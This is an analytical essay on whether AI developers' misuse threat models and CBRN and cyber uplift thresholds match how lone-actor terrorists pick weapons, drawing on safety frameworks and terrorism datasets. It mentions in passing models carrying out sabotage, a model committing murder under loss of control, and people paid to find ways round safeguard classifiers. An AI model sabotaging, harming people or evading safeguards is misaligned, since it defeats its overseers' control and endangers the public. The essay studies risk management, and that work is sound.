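# Do AI misuse threat models misjudge how lone attackers innovate?

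## The question and the terms it turns on

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for ways people could use them to do harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety policies developers have published set their risk thresholds for two dangers: that a model might help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. The paper bases this on a list maintained by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

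People acting alone have committed the largest share of terrorist attacks in Europe since the late 2010s. In *The New Grey Zone*, Neumann (2026) writes that they typically use simple means, such as a knife or a vehicle.

Some terrorism researchers conclude that attention to AI-enabled terrorism is misdirected. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that much of the discussion relies on hypothetical catastrophes, while terrorists choose what is cheap, readily available and easy to use. They add that time officials spend on AI-enabled terrorism is taken from other counterterrorism work. They argue that terrorists do innovate, but by finding new uses for ordinary things, and seldom by using cutting-edge knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise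 predicts that AI will give individual terrorists some help, but less than pessimists fear.

Glazzard and his co-authors were writing about all kinds of terrorists, including organisations, and they mainly criticise analysts and officials. A narrower question is whether their criticism also applies to AI developers' own tests and holds for people who act alone. Answering it requires more carefully defined terms than the public debate has used.

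### Terms

A misuse threat model describes who might use an AI system to do harm, by what path, and where the system would make the difference. For example, a swindler who writes poor English might use a chatbot to write letters to pensioners, and the chatbot makes the difference by correcting the bad spelling that used to give him away. A critic could dispute any one of these three parts without disputing the other two. Zhang complains that evaluators often don't specify the person, or pick one without evidence.

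Uplift is the extra ability an AI system gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools. A chatbot that prints a bread recipe gives a home baker no uplift, since any search engine will find one. It may give a good deal of uplift if it correctly identifies the baker's mistake from a photograph of a failed loaf. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as how dough should feel. When AI systems are tested for weapons uplift, the hard cases concern help with tacit knowledge, because much of the written information is already public.

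CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chemical weapons injure through toxicity, biological ones through living organisms or the toxins they make, radiological ones through radiation or contamination, and nuclear ones through the energy of fission or fusion. A deliberate release of smallpox would be a biological attack. Some writers add explosives and use the term CBRNE, which *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) mentions. This broader term would put a homemade bomb in the same category as a nuclear device.

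A conventional attack uses firearms, blades, vehicles, fire or ordinary explosives. Burning a parked police van is an example. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists the methods that Europol recorded for 2024 as arson, bombings, stabbings and shootings, all of which are conventional.

Emulation means copying the method, target or presentation of an earlier attack. For example, a vandal might read about a slogan painted on a town hall and paint the same slogan on the hall in his own town. Gill and colleagues (2013) observed in *Malevolent Creativity in Terrorist Organizations* that terrorist organisations both imitate and innovate. At the time, researchers had modelled imitation far more thoroughly than innovation.

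Malevolent creativity is the production of ideas that are both original and meant to harm. Malevolent innovation is carrying such an idea out. A wedding guest who thinks of a new way to ruin the best man's speech shows malevolent creativity, and if he does it, that is malevolent innovation. *Malevolent Creativity and Malevolent Innovation* makes this distinction because earlier research had confused the two, and its subtitle describes the link between them as "critical but tenuous". The distinction matters for judging AI systems because a model might give people more harmful ideas without bringing any of them closer to acting, or it might help someone carry out an idea that is decades old. Psychologists also apply the term "malevolent creativity" well outside terrorism, and Perchtold-Stefan et al. (2025), in *Generating evaluating endorsing and implementing malevolent creativity*, treat the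 September 11 attacks as an extreme case.

An affordance is what a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word. In the usual example, the same tree can be food, a lookout or an escape from a predator, depending on who uses it. Glazzard and colleagues build their case on this idea. They argue that an analyst can learn little from a list of a chatbot's features until someone asks what a terrorist would find useful in it.

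### Who counts as alone

A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction or direct help from a group, even if a group inspired it. For example, a man who reads a movement's pamphlets and sets fire to an empty office is a lone actor if he has no dealings with the movement's members, but not if the movement picked the office for him. Schuurman and Carthy (2023) use much the same definition in *Who Commits Terrorism Alone?*. They avoid the term "lone wolf" because it suggests a cunning and isolation that most of these people lack.

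American security agencies judged in 2022 that lone actors were the most lethal domestic extremist threat. CNA (2025), a US research organisation, gives the usual reason police find them hard to catch, which is that a person acting alone leaves few traces.

Lone attackers often have more contact with other people, and tell them more, than the term suggests. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 people from Europe and North America, most of them from an existing dataset of lone actors. Sixty-two percent had been in contact with radicals, extremists or terrorists, and 31 percent had at some time taken part in a radical or terrorist group. Eighty-six percent had told someone about their convictions, and 26 percent had revealed a specific plan. The team chose cases partly by how much information was available about the planning,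 and people who talk more presumably leave fuller records, so the disclosure rates may be too high. In *End of the Lone Wolf* (Schuurman, Lindekilde and colleagues, 2017), several of the same researchers concluded that truly lone attackers are rare enough to be anomalies and asked whether to retire the category.

McBride, Strayer and colleagues (2025), a team at CNA, tried measuring the ties instead. In *Domestic Terrorism Offender-Level Database (DTOLD)*, they used twenty variables to give an affiliation score to each of some 320 people who had committed domestic terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Acting alone adds nothing to the score, one accomplice adds two points, and a radicalised friend or relative adds two more. Most scores fell in the middle and few people scored zero, whereas two distinct kinds of terrorist would have produced clusters at both ends. The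 man who opened fire on Republican politicians at a baseball practice in 2017 scored four, although he had radicalised independently and had no ties to extremist groups.

The finding is slightly weaker than it looks because the team filled in missing facts with the most common value, which makes people look more alike. The scoring also gives offenders a point if they claimed inspiration from an earlier attack. This matters for any study of imitation, because it counts copying a stranger as a tie. CNA's *The Role of Extremist Communities in Radicalization* (2026) describes related work, a case study of the lone attackers of Utøya, Christchurch and Bærum titled "Imagined Extremist Communities".

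The number of attackers who count as lone actors depends on how researchers define the term. A definition that rules out any radical contacts excludes about 34 of the 55 cases and leaves around 16, with another five unclear. One that rules out only outside help in preparing the attack excludes about 16 and keeps most of the rest. Classifying a single case differently can also change the results substantially. Schuurman and colleagues discuss Timothy McVeigh among lone actors who received assistance, even though an accomplice helped him prepare the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Reclassifying him would remove 168 deaths from the lone-actor total.

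Researchers also disagree about whether pairs and trios count as lone actors. Countering Lone Actor Terrorism, a large European project, included them. Schuurman and colleagues exclude them because two people plotting together already put pressure on each other, and one may lead while the other follows. *Patterns of Lone Attackers* warns that such differences make it problematic to pool data or compare studies.

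Motive complicates the definition of a lone attacker as much as the involvement of other people does. McBride and colleagues left out 53 people whose motives were at least partly Islamist, because they read the FBI's definition of domestic terrorism as excluding them. A US government dataset, *Lone Offender Terrorists and Mass Murderers in the United States*, puts solo terrorists, lone-actor terrorists and mass murderers without an ideology in three separate groups. Some recent attackers would be hard to place in any of them. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* describes perpetrators who mix political symbols with personal humiliation, a wish for notoriety and admiration for earlier killers. Neumann's term "grey zone" covers much the same cases. An AI developer has less reason than a prosecutor to care whether such a person is a terrorist, since the chatbot's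 contribution would be the same either way. But to find out how often such people attack, and with what, the developer has to rely on datasets that classify them differently.

### Three claims in one charge

The criticism that threat models are misdirected combines three claims: evaluators picture the wrong person, trace the wrong path to harm, and measure the wrong thing. Each could be true without the others. Even if all three were true, they would not settle where a developer should spend its effort, because of tail risk, the part of total expected harm that comes from rare, very large events. A threat model can be wrong about nearly every attacker and still be right about the rare one who causes such an event.

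A recent Amazon-led study shows the kind of attacker evaluators have in mind. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited people with a little scientific education. For the chemical scenarios, participants needed at least one college-level course but no finished degree in the field. Each participant then played a persona with a life history, a route into extremism and a motive. Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the adversary in advance by six attributes, including technical sophistication, money and time. None of the six covers the adversary's motive or inventiveness.

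The wrong-person claim gains support if real attackers, and people whom police caught while planning, lack the schooling, patience or ambition that evaluators assume, and if those who consulted chatbots look no different. It loses support if a steady minority fits the description. However, records of past attacks contain people who made some progress with the tools of their day. Someone who wanted a biological weapon, found the task hopeless and gave up may have left no record, yet a capable model might help that person. The absence of such people from the records is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than it seems. Developers' threat models also include attackers who don't work alone. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction, and no study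 of lone attackers bears on that risk.

Evaluators could be right about who the attacker is and still be wrong about how he would attack. Developers can reply that their tests are meant to measure uplift, which is how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could do without it. Driving a van into a crowd takes no expert advice, so a chatbot can add little to it, and testers do better to study attacks where it might add a lot. On this reasoning, testers leave out simple attacks deliberately, and the omission doesn't show how well they understand terrorists.

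The best reply to it is that AI could increase the number of attempts. The expected harm from any method is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success causes. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* links AI help with planning to both the attempt rate and the success rate. A chatbot could lead to more stabbings by strengthening someone's resolve, even if it made no stabbing more likely to succeed. The claim is therefore supported by case files in which a chatbot helped a conventional plot progress, and by technical plots that failed at steps where written advice is no use. Trials in which beginners with a model complete practical work that beginners without one cannot would count against the claim, as would cases of a single person doing grave damage by cyberattack with AI help.

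The claim about measurement is the least familiar, and possibly the most useful to a developer. Gupta and colleagues gave participants the class of weapon, the agent and the target, then asked for a plan. They also limited the study to scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. Both choices make sense for their purpose, since plans made with and without a model are hard to compare if every participant is planning something different. But the study cannot measure whether the model changes what a person chooses to do, and a lone attacker's inventiveness, if there is any, would show in that choice. Other tests report a refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, which covers only the requests the testers thought to write.

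To support the claim, someone would have to show that models with similar scores on set tasks differ in how much they help people who bring their own ideas, or that real plotters got a kind of help that no test measures. The claim would be weaker if existing scores predicted well what people managed in practice, or if open-ended exercises kept turning up only methods that the tests already cover.

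## How AI developers build misuse threat models

AI developers turn their misuse threat models into rules about when they may release a new system. They publish these rules in documents that Zhang calls frontier safety policies, which became common after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Under the rules, a developer must put certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability.

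To build a misuse threat model, a developer picks an attacker, a harm and a path from one to the other, then looks for the step that stops most people. Someone who wants to forge a Vermeer, for example, can easily buy canvas and paint, but he can't paint like Vermeer. The developer then asks whether the AI model would get the attacker past that step. If it might, the developer describes the ability in a capability threshold, tests new models against it, and prepares safeguards for models that reach it.

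Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated April 2025, and the company still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). When Zhang surveyed the industry in April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was in version 3.0, dated September 2025.

A company can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 as its public summary for the code, and the document also covers California's law on frontier AI.

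| Document | Misuse it covers | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel | For known weapons, people with "basic technical backgrounds"; for novel ones, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | A "novice" for known weapons; an expert for novel ones |
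| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, as quoted by Zhang | CBRN; cyberattacks | "Low to medium resourced actors" for CBRN; "well-resourced state actors" for cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (EU code and California law) | CBRN; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | The same novice and expert; "small organizations" for cyberattacks |

### Which harms count

OpenAI explains its choice of harms most fully. In the *Preparedness Framework* it sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria:

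- There must be a believable path from the AI's ability to severe harm.
- OpenAI must be able to measure the ability.
- The harm must be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- It must be "net new", so that the same attacker could not have done it at that scale and cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The damage must be immediate, or impossible to repair.

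Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet OpenAI's severity threshold. OpenAI writes that it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

Nuclear and radiological weapons do not meet OpenAI's criteria, although a nuclear bomb is clearly severe, and OpenAI lists them as an area for further research. In its governance framework, OpenAI explains that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, fissile material and specialised equipment, and that nobody can study the problem fully without access to classified information. When choosing which weapons to focus on, OpenAI therefore considers how many people they could kill, whether a model's help could be decisive, and whether the company could test for that.

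Anthropic explains more briefly that it wants to limit its policy to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Its examples of catastrophe are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two concern AI systems that carry out sabotage and AI that automates research. Unlike most developers, it has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet Zhang notes that it kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. A missing threshold is therefore weak evidence that a company ignores a danger, although it means the company has promised less about that danger in advance.

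### The step that stops people

For biological and chemical weapons, both companies assume that most would-be attackers lack expertise. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons applies to a model that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, because the company considers their scarcity "the primary barrier". For known weapons, OpenAI's governance framework describes help that resembles talking to an expert and lets a non-specialist correct mistakes. Such help is close to tacit knowledge, a more demanding standard than reciting textbook facts. Uplift trials and the records of failed plots can help show whether a lack of expertise is what stops people.

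Measuring "extra help" requires a baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world whose best AI dates from 2023. A fixed date helps show cumulative gains, which a developer might miss if it compared each model only with the one before. But over time the baseline becomes less like a real attacker's options, which already include last year's chatbots.

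The two companies' thresholds also extend to different stages of an attack. OpenAI's threshold for novices covers creating a weapon, while Anthropic's covers people who "create/obtain and deploy" one. A model that helped produce a weapon but not deploy it might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Anthropic's.

### The assumed novice

OpenAI defines its "novice" as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Neither describes an average member of the public. According to Zhang, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and the Emirati company G42 to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". These people could differ by several years of study, and a model might help one of them a great deal and another very little.

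Four of the twelve developers in Zhang's survey describe no attacker at all. The start-up Magic gave the most exact description in 2024, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Vague descriptions make the tests harder to interpret. For instance, a tester has to decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, and Zhang points out that the right number depends on the attacker's time and money.

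The attacker a company has in mind also affects how well it guards its model against theft. Google DeepMind reasons that the people who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to be as capable of stealing a model as a criminal syndicate. Presumably that justifies lighter protection against theft for this risk than a threat model built around states would. If DeepMind has the wrong attacker in mind, it may also have chosen the wrong level of protection.

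None of the thresholds includes an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. This omission is strange because OpenAI's stated worry about novices is the "likelihood and frequency" of biological and chemical terrorism, and both depend on the number of attempts. Anthropic comes closer to addressing this in a note on a 2025 revision, where it writes that its threat models for basic weapons "entail large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". On that reasoning, the total risk could be high even if very few users were dangerous.

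The frameworks also cover only a narrow range of innovators. In both companies' thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, a novice makes an existing weapon, while an expert or a well-funded team creates a new one. In OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks, the model itself devises "novel strategies" from a general goal. Neither company has a threshold for a person with little skill who finds a new use for something ordinary, which is how Glazzard and colleagues think terrorists usually innovate. This omission may be reasonable if such ideas rarely kill thousands, but it follows from how OpenAI defines severity, and neither company cites a finding about what unskilled attackers think of.

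### From threshold to safeguard

Zhang describes three main ways developers test for dangerous abilities. Automated tests give the model fixed questions or tasks; one has 322 questions on practical know-how in virology laboratories. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who don't.

OpenAI begins with automated tests because they are quick to repeat. Some of these tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. The company therefore also consults experts and commissions longer studies. The final decision is a judgement based on all the evidence. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it sometimes treated the model as if it had.

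On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two levels, for cyberattacks. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models and stricter monitoring of Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

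The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. While the company was still unsure about Astra, it paused much of the work but continued some training and testing under tighter security. An outsider could not easily have predicted that response from the framework alone.

Anthropic's main safeguard against chemical and biological weapons is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous content. It exempts some trusted users from this screening, pays people who find ways around the safeguards, and gathers intelligence on threats. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches "High", the lower of its two levels.

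Anthropic now ties its safeguards less strictly to thresholds. It originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to maintain or improve its present protections against basic chemical and biological weapons.

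### How outsiders rate the modelling

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54 percent.

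| Part of the framework | Median score | Score if a company matched its best peer on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |

Risk identification, the part with the lowest median, includes risk modelling, which means working out how a danger would lead to actual harm. It also includes searching for dangers nobody has listed yet, on which most companies scored close to zero. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks concentrate on fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks and do not define a process for detecting new threats. Every company also scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without giving them a measurable meaning.

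The grades measure what companies published, and a developer may do more or less than it publishes. The team acknowledges that its scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Anthropic now requires its regular risk reports to explain how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, which might earn it a better mark for risk identification. The near-zero scores on unknown risks matter most for the question of how attackers innovate, because a developer with no method for finding unlisted dangers is relying on attackers not to come up with new ones.

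Zhang wants to correct a different weakness, the vague definition of the attacker. He describes the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, money, time, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, and equipment and infrastructure. Specifying these before a test, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis in advance, would stop anyone from redefining the novice after seeing the results.

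Older schemes are narrower. The RAND Corporation sorts people who might steal an AI model into five tiers, and the second-lowest includes a single person skilled in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000. STIX, a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, has seven grades of sophistication, and the second highest is "innovator". Innovation rarely appears in such schemes, and STIX ties it to great technical skill, so someone with a simple weapon and an unexpected idea would get a low grade.

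### Where conventional violence sits

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold for shootings, stabbings or arson. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the framework's five criteria make the reason fairly clear. Such attacks do immediate harm, and a chatbot's advice could plausibly contribute to them. But they fail the severity criterion, because a conventional attack by one person does not normally kill thousands, and the "net new" criterion, because people carried out such attacks long before chatbots existed. How much weight the severity criterion deserves depends on how one compares frequent small attacks with rare catastrophes.

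Severity is a weaker explanation for what OpenAI left out of the governance framework it wrote for regulators. The company counts a risk as systemic if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths in a single incident. The Christchurch gunman killed 51 people in 2019, yet none of the framework's four categories covers a user who commits a mass shooting with a model's help. The framework does mention murder under loss of control, but as something a model might do on its own.

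Both companies deal with conventional violence outside these frameworks. Anthropic leaves harms not covered by its scaling policy to its usage policy, which sets rules for users, and to research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI writes that its wider safety measures address many harms below the framework's bar. Developers train models to decline violent requests and then measure the refusal rate. Outside groups have also begun to run tests. Under its framework, OpenAI cannot release a model at the High level for biological weapons until safeguards are ready, but neither company's framework requires it to delay a release if a model answers too many questions about attacking a crowd.

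Violent incidents linked to chatbot users in 2026 did not change this at either company. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July. In the update log, Anthropic (2026) describes the spring revisions as changes to outside review, the definition of automated research and the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, among other things. The July revision added nothing on conventional attacks either. OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but it cited cyber capability, monitoring and alignment as the reasons. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the new training safeguards as still in progress.

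OpenAI announced on 30 October that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, including the weapons they used and how they got them. ChatGPT will also be more cautious with information a user could misuse if that user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) summarises the announcement and notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its law enforcement referrals. Teenagers will get narrower answers about weapons even in chats that seem harmless, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI also plans to publish a community safety report in 2027, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*.

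The new rules rest on different reasoning from the thresholds. When OpenAI measures uplift, it excludes information that anyone could already find in 2021, because the attacker had it anyway. Under the October rules, ChatGPT will withhold details of past massacres even when other websites provide them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. This makes more sense if dwelling on an earlier attack can encourage someone to copy it than if missing knowledge is the only obstacle to an attack. The rules also have ChatGPT look for signs of danger in what a user has recently written, whereas the thresholds define the attacker by education and resources.

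## How lone attackers choose their weapons

AI developers start from a short list of weapons that could kill thousands and ask whether a model would help someone make one. Their frameworks contain little about why a person would choose such a weapon. One way to understand that choice is as a filter, in which an attacker rules out nearly every tool that could do harm because it costs too much, is hard to get, fails too often or takes too long to learn. Commuters similarly take the bus across a city, although a helicopter would be faster, because the bus is cheap and familiar.

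### The tests a weapon has to pass

The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed nine of these tests in 2007, with initials that spell MURDEROUS. Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how violent groups adopt new technology, later published an overlapping list of ten. In their article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, Glazzard and his co-authors sorted all nineteen items into three groups: capability (what the tool can do), availability (how easily an attacker can make use of it), and effect (what it achieves physically and in people's minds).

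| Group | Clarke and Newman | Cronin |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Multi-purpose, removable, reliable | Multi-use, transportable, concealable, mature, customisable |
| Availability | Obtainable, uncomplicated, undetectable, safe | Accessible, cheap, simple to use, commercially available |
| Effect | Destructive, enjoyable | Effective |

The sorting is rough, since "concealable" counts as capability and "undetectable" as availability, though the two words mean nearly the same thing. Glazzard and colleagues also warn that nobody has tested either list and that several of the items are open to dispute. A proper test would be hard to run because a researcher would need to know which weapons attackers considered and rejected, and case files mostly record the weapon they used.

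The lists also don't weight their criteria, so they can't predict what someone will do when a weapon meets some but not others. On New Year's Day 2025, a man who had pledged allegiance to Islamic State drove a pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. CSIS points out that such a simple method gave the authorities fewer chances to discover the plan, but also made the attack far less destructive than one like September 11. Clarke and Newman's list includes both "undetectable" and "destructive", but gives no way to tell which matters more to a given attacker.

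Neither list includes novelty, and one of Cronin's criteria, that a weapon be "mature", counts against it. This fits the view that attackers are conservative about weapons, but a weapon that fails the criteria one year can meet them later. Craciunas and Muro observe in *Lone-Actor terrorism in Europe* that the invention of dynamite in 1867 let one person cause destruction on a scale that had been impossible before, and that a wave of anarchist terrorism rose at about the same time. Glazzard and colleagues say that terrorists have adopted new means of communication, such as newspapers, television and social media, much more quickly than new weapons.

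An attacker can only apply these tests to a tool as he understands it, and he may miss some of its affordances. A cook who has lost her rolling pin can roll out pastry with a wine bottle, because its sides are smooth and round, but this affordance is hidden until she notices the resemblance. People can also see an affordance that isn't there, which psychologists and designers call a false affordance. For example, they may pull the handle of a door that only opens by pushing.

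A chatbot might point out a use for something ordinary that an attacker had overlooked, or it might convince him that a weapon is within his reach when it isn't. Glazzard and colleagues write that there are many scenarios of chatbots inventing new attack methods, but little evidence of a workable path from a prompt to an undiscovered method. They mention that invented answers may cause terrorists problems, but do not try to measure how often chatbots mislead attackers.

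Chatbots plainly pass the availability tests for adoption by attackers: they are free or cheap, easy to use, and feel safe to the user. Whether they change which weapons get through the filter is a separate question. Good advice could make a weapon less complicated to use and perhaps more reliable, but it would do much less to make the weapon cheaper or easier to obtain, and nothing to make it more enjoyable. A developer who tests only for expert advice is therefore testing whether a model would change a few of the nineteen items. That would be enough to matter only if those few items are what keep a catastrophic weapon out of reach.

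### What lone attackers have used

*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examines the backgrounds, social ties and earlier behaviour of 119 lone-actor terrorists. Later researchers have relied heavily on its dataset. Schuurman and colleagues drew 43 of their 55 cases from it. One researcher coded all 55 cases on 198 variables, mostly from public sources, and no second coder formally checked the work.

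Firearms were the most common weapon, and 62 percent of the attackers chose them. Forty-four percent tried to build explosives, and only 13 percent had incendiary devices. Few of the attackers prepared with much care. Fifteen percent had a military or paramilitary background, and about a third took firearms training or practised shooting alone, although the records were unclear on this in around three in ten cases. Thirteen percent looked for extra money, and 11 percent found a separate place to prepare.

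The most useful finding for an AI developer is that many lone attackers seem to have wanted to do something violent, and begun gathering the means, before they gave much thought to what it would be. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that lone actors may fit their intentions to their abilities rather than the other way round. Attackers had acquired only 47 percent of the firearms specifically for an attack. Some already owned guns for hunting or sport, or out of fascination, and others had used them in ordinary crime. Such a person plans around the gun he already has instead of comparing weapons against a list of criteria. An uplift study that assigns each participant a weapon leaves out the stage at which attackers settle on one.

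The European project Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism recorded plots as well as attacks. *Analysing the Processes of Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) describes its database, which covers 120 people in thirty countries between 2000 and 2014 and has more than 70 variables. The researchers found possible cases in the Global Terrorism Database, a public record of attacks worldwide, and then investigated them using news reports.

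Palombi and Gomis (2016), in *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, analysed the weapons in that database. Only 24 of its 72 attacks were fatal, and they killed 195 people in total. Attackers with firearms carried out a third of the attacks and caused almost 90 percent of the deaths. Explosives featured in 31.6 percent of the plots and caused 4 percent of the deaths.

All of that 4 percent came from the bomb Anders Breivik set off in Oslo in 2011. It killed eight people, and he then shot dead most of his 77 victims on the island of Utøya. Without his attack, firearms would still account for roughly nine in ten deaths in the database. Palombi and Gomis attribute the difference mainly to skill, since a person can use a gun effectively with little training, while a bomb usually takes more.

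These figures suggest that at least some lone attackers will accept more difficulty to get a deadlier weapon, which is what developers worry about. In the European data, 54 percent of the firearms were illegal, which means many attackers went to some trouble and risk to get one when a kitchen knife would have been easier. The extra difficulty was modest, though, and the gun worked once they had it.

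Lone attackers have used knives more often since 2014. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades* identifies 109 edged-weapon attacks by lone actors in the Global Terrorism Database, 93 of them between 2014 and 2020. Three quarters of the 109 were in Western Europe or North America. Different teams or methods produced the data in different periods, so better recording may account for part of the rise.

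The largest count of lone-actor attacks, by Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir in HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, covers 923 attacks in 64 countries between 2010 and 2024. Two coders, working independently, recorded the attacks from media reports. Knives and other hand-held weapons were by far the most common, followed by pistols, explosives, vehicles and rifles. About half of the attacks happened in Israel and the Palestinian territories, so the ranking may look different elsewhere. Just over a quarter of the attacks killed anyone.

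In the HSToday data, attacks with explosives are deadlier than attacks with knives or pistols, but in the European data, lone actors' bombs killed almost nobody. The two datasets overlap for only five years and cover very different places, and their results don't contradict each other. But an estimate of how dangerous a lone bomber is, if based on only one dataset, would depend mostly on which places that dataset covers.

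A simple weapon such as a vehicle can kill many people. Craciunas and Muro collected 56 attacks, including some that failed or that police foiled, by 46 lone actors in Europe between 2001 and 2021. Most of the attacks used very simple means and killed few people or none. Yet one of the 46 drove a truck into a crowd in Nice in 2016 and killed 86 people, more than Breivik killed after long preparation. Craciunas and Muro describe their collection as a selection of cases that the press covered, so small attacks probably make up a larger share of all attacks than of their data.

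Nearly all this research is weakened by its reliance on press coverage. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2024) used a better source in *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales*, coding specialist risk assessment reports on 143 attackers convicted of extremist offences and sentenced between 1983 and 2021. Over that period, lone attacks became more prominent and group attacks less so. The internet was important in how lone actors and pairs prepared, but less so for groups, which suggests that people acting alone have more use for outside information. Assessors did not rate lone actors as more or less of a risk than the other attackers.

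A sample of convicted people excludes attackers who died. In the HSToday data, the attacker died in more than a third of attacks, and deadlier attacks were more likely to end that way. The most lethal attackers are therefore the most likely to be missing from the best records.

### How much harm they do

CSIS holds that lone attackers are generally less capable than organised groups and so less destructive. Schuurman and colleagues cite earlier research that found 0.62 deaths per attack by lone actors, against about 1.60 for groups, but American data show the opposite pattern.

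In *Attacks from lone terrorists in the US are more severe*, Turner, Chermak and Freilich compared 230 incidents from the US Extremist Crime Database. They included only attacks in which someone died, because many terrorists never intend to kill and including them would make their side of the comparison look mild. For every death that a lone actor caused, attackers from formal or informal groups caused just over 0.6, and people who acted with others but outside any clear group caused about 0.4. With injuries included, the figures fell to roughly 0.3 and 0.2. Lone actors were more lethal in the analysis both with and without the September 11 attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing, though most of the differences in deaths were marginal.

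This is good evidence that a lone attacker who succeeds in killing can do at least as much damage as a group. It is weaker evidence about lone attackers in general, because the sample excludes those who tried to kill and failed. Lone actors could fail far more often than groups and still look deadlier. Turner and colleagues also adjusted for weapon type, which was sensible for their purpose but means they did not compare how well lone actors and groups choose weapons.

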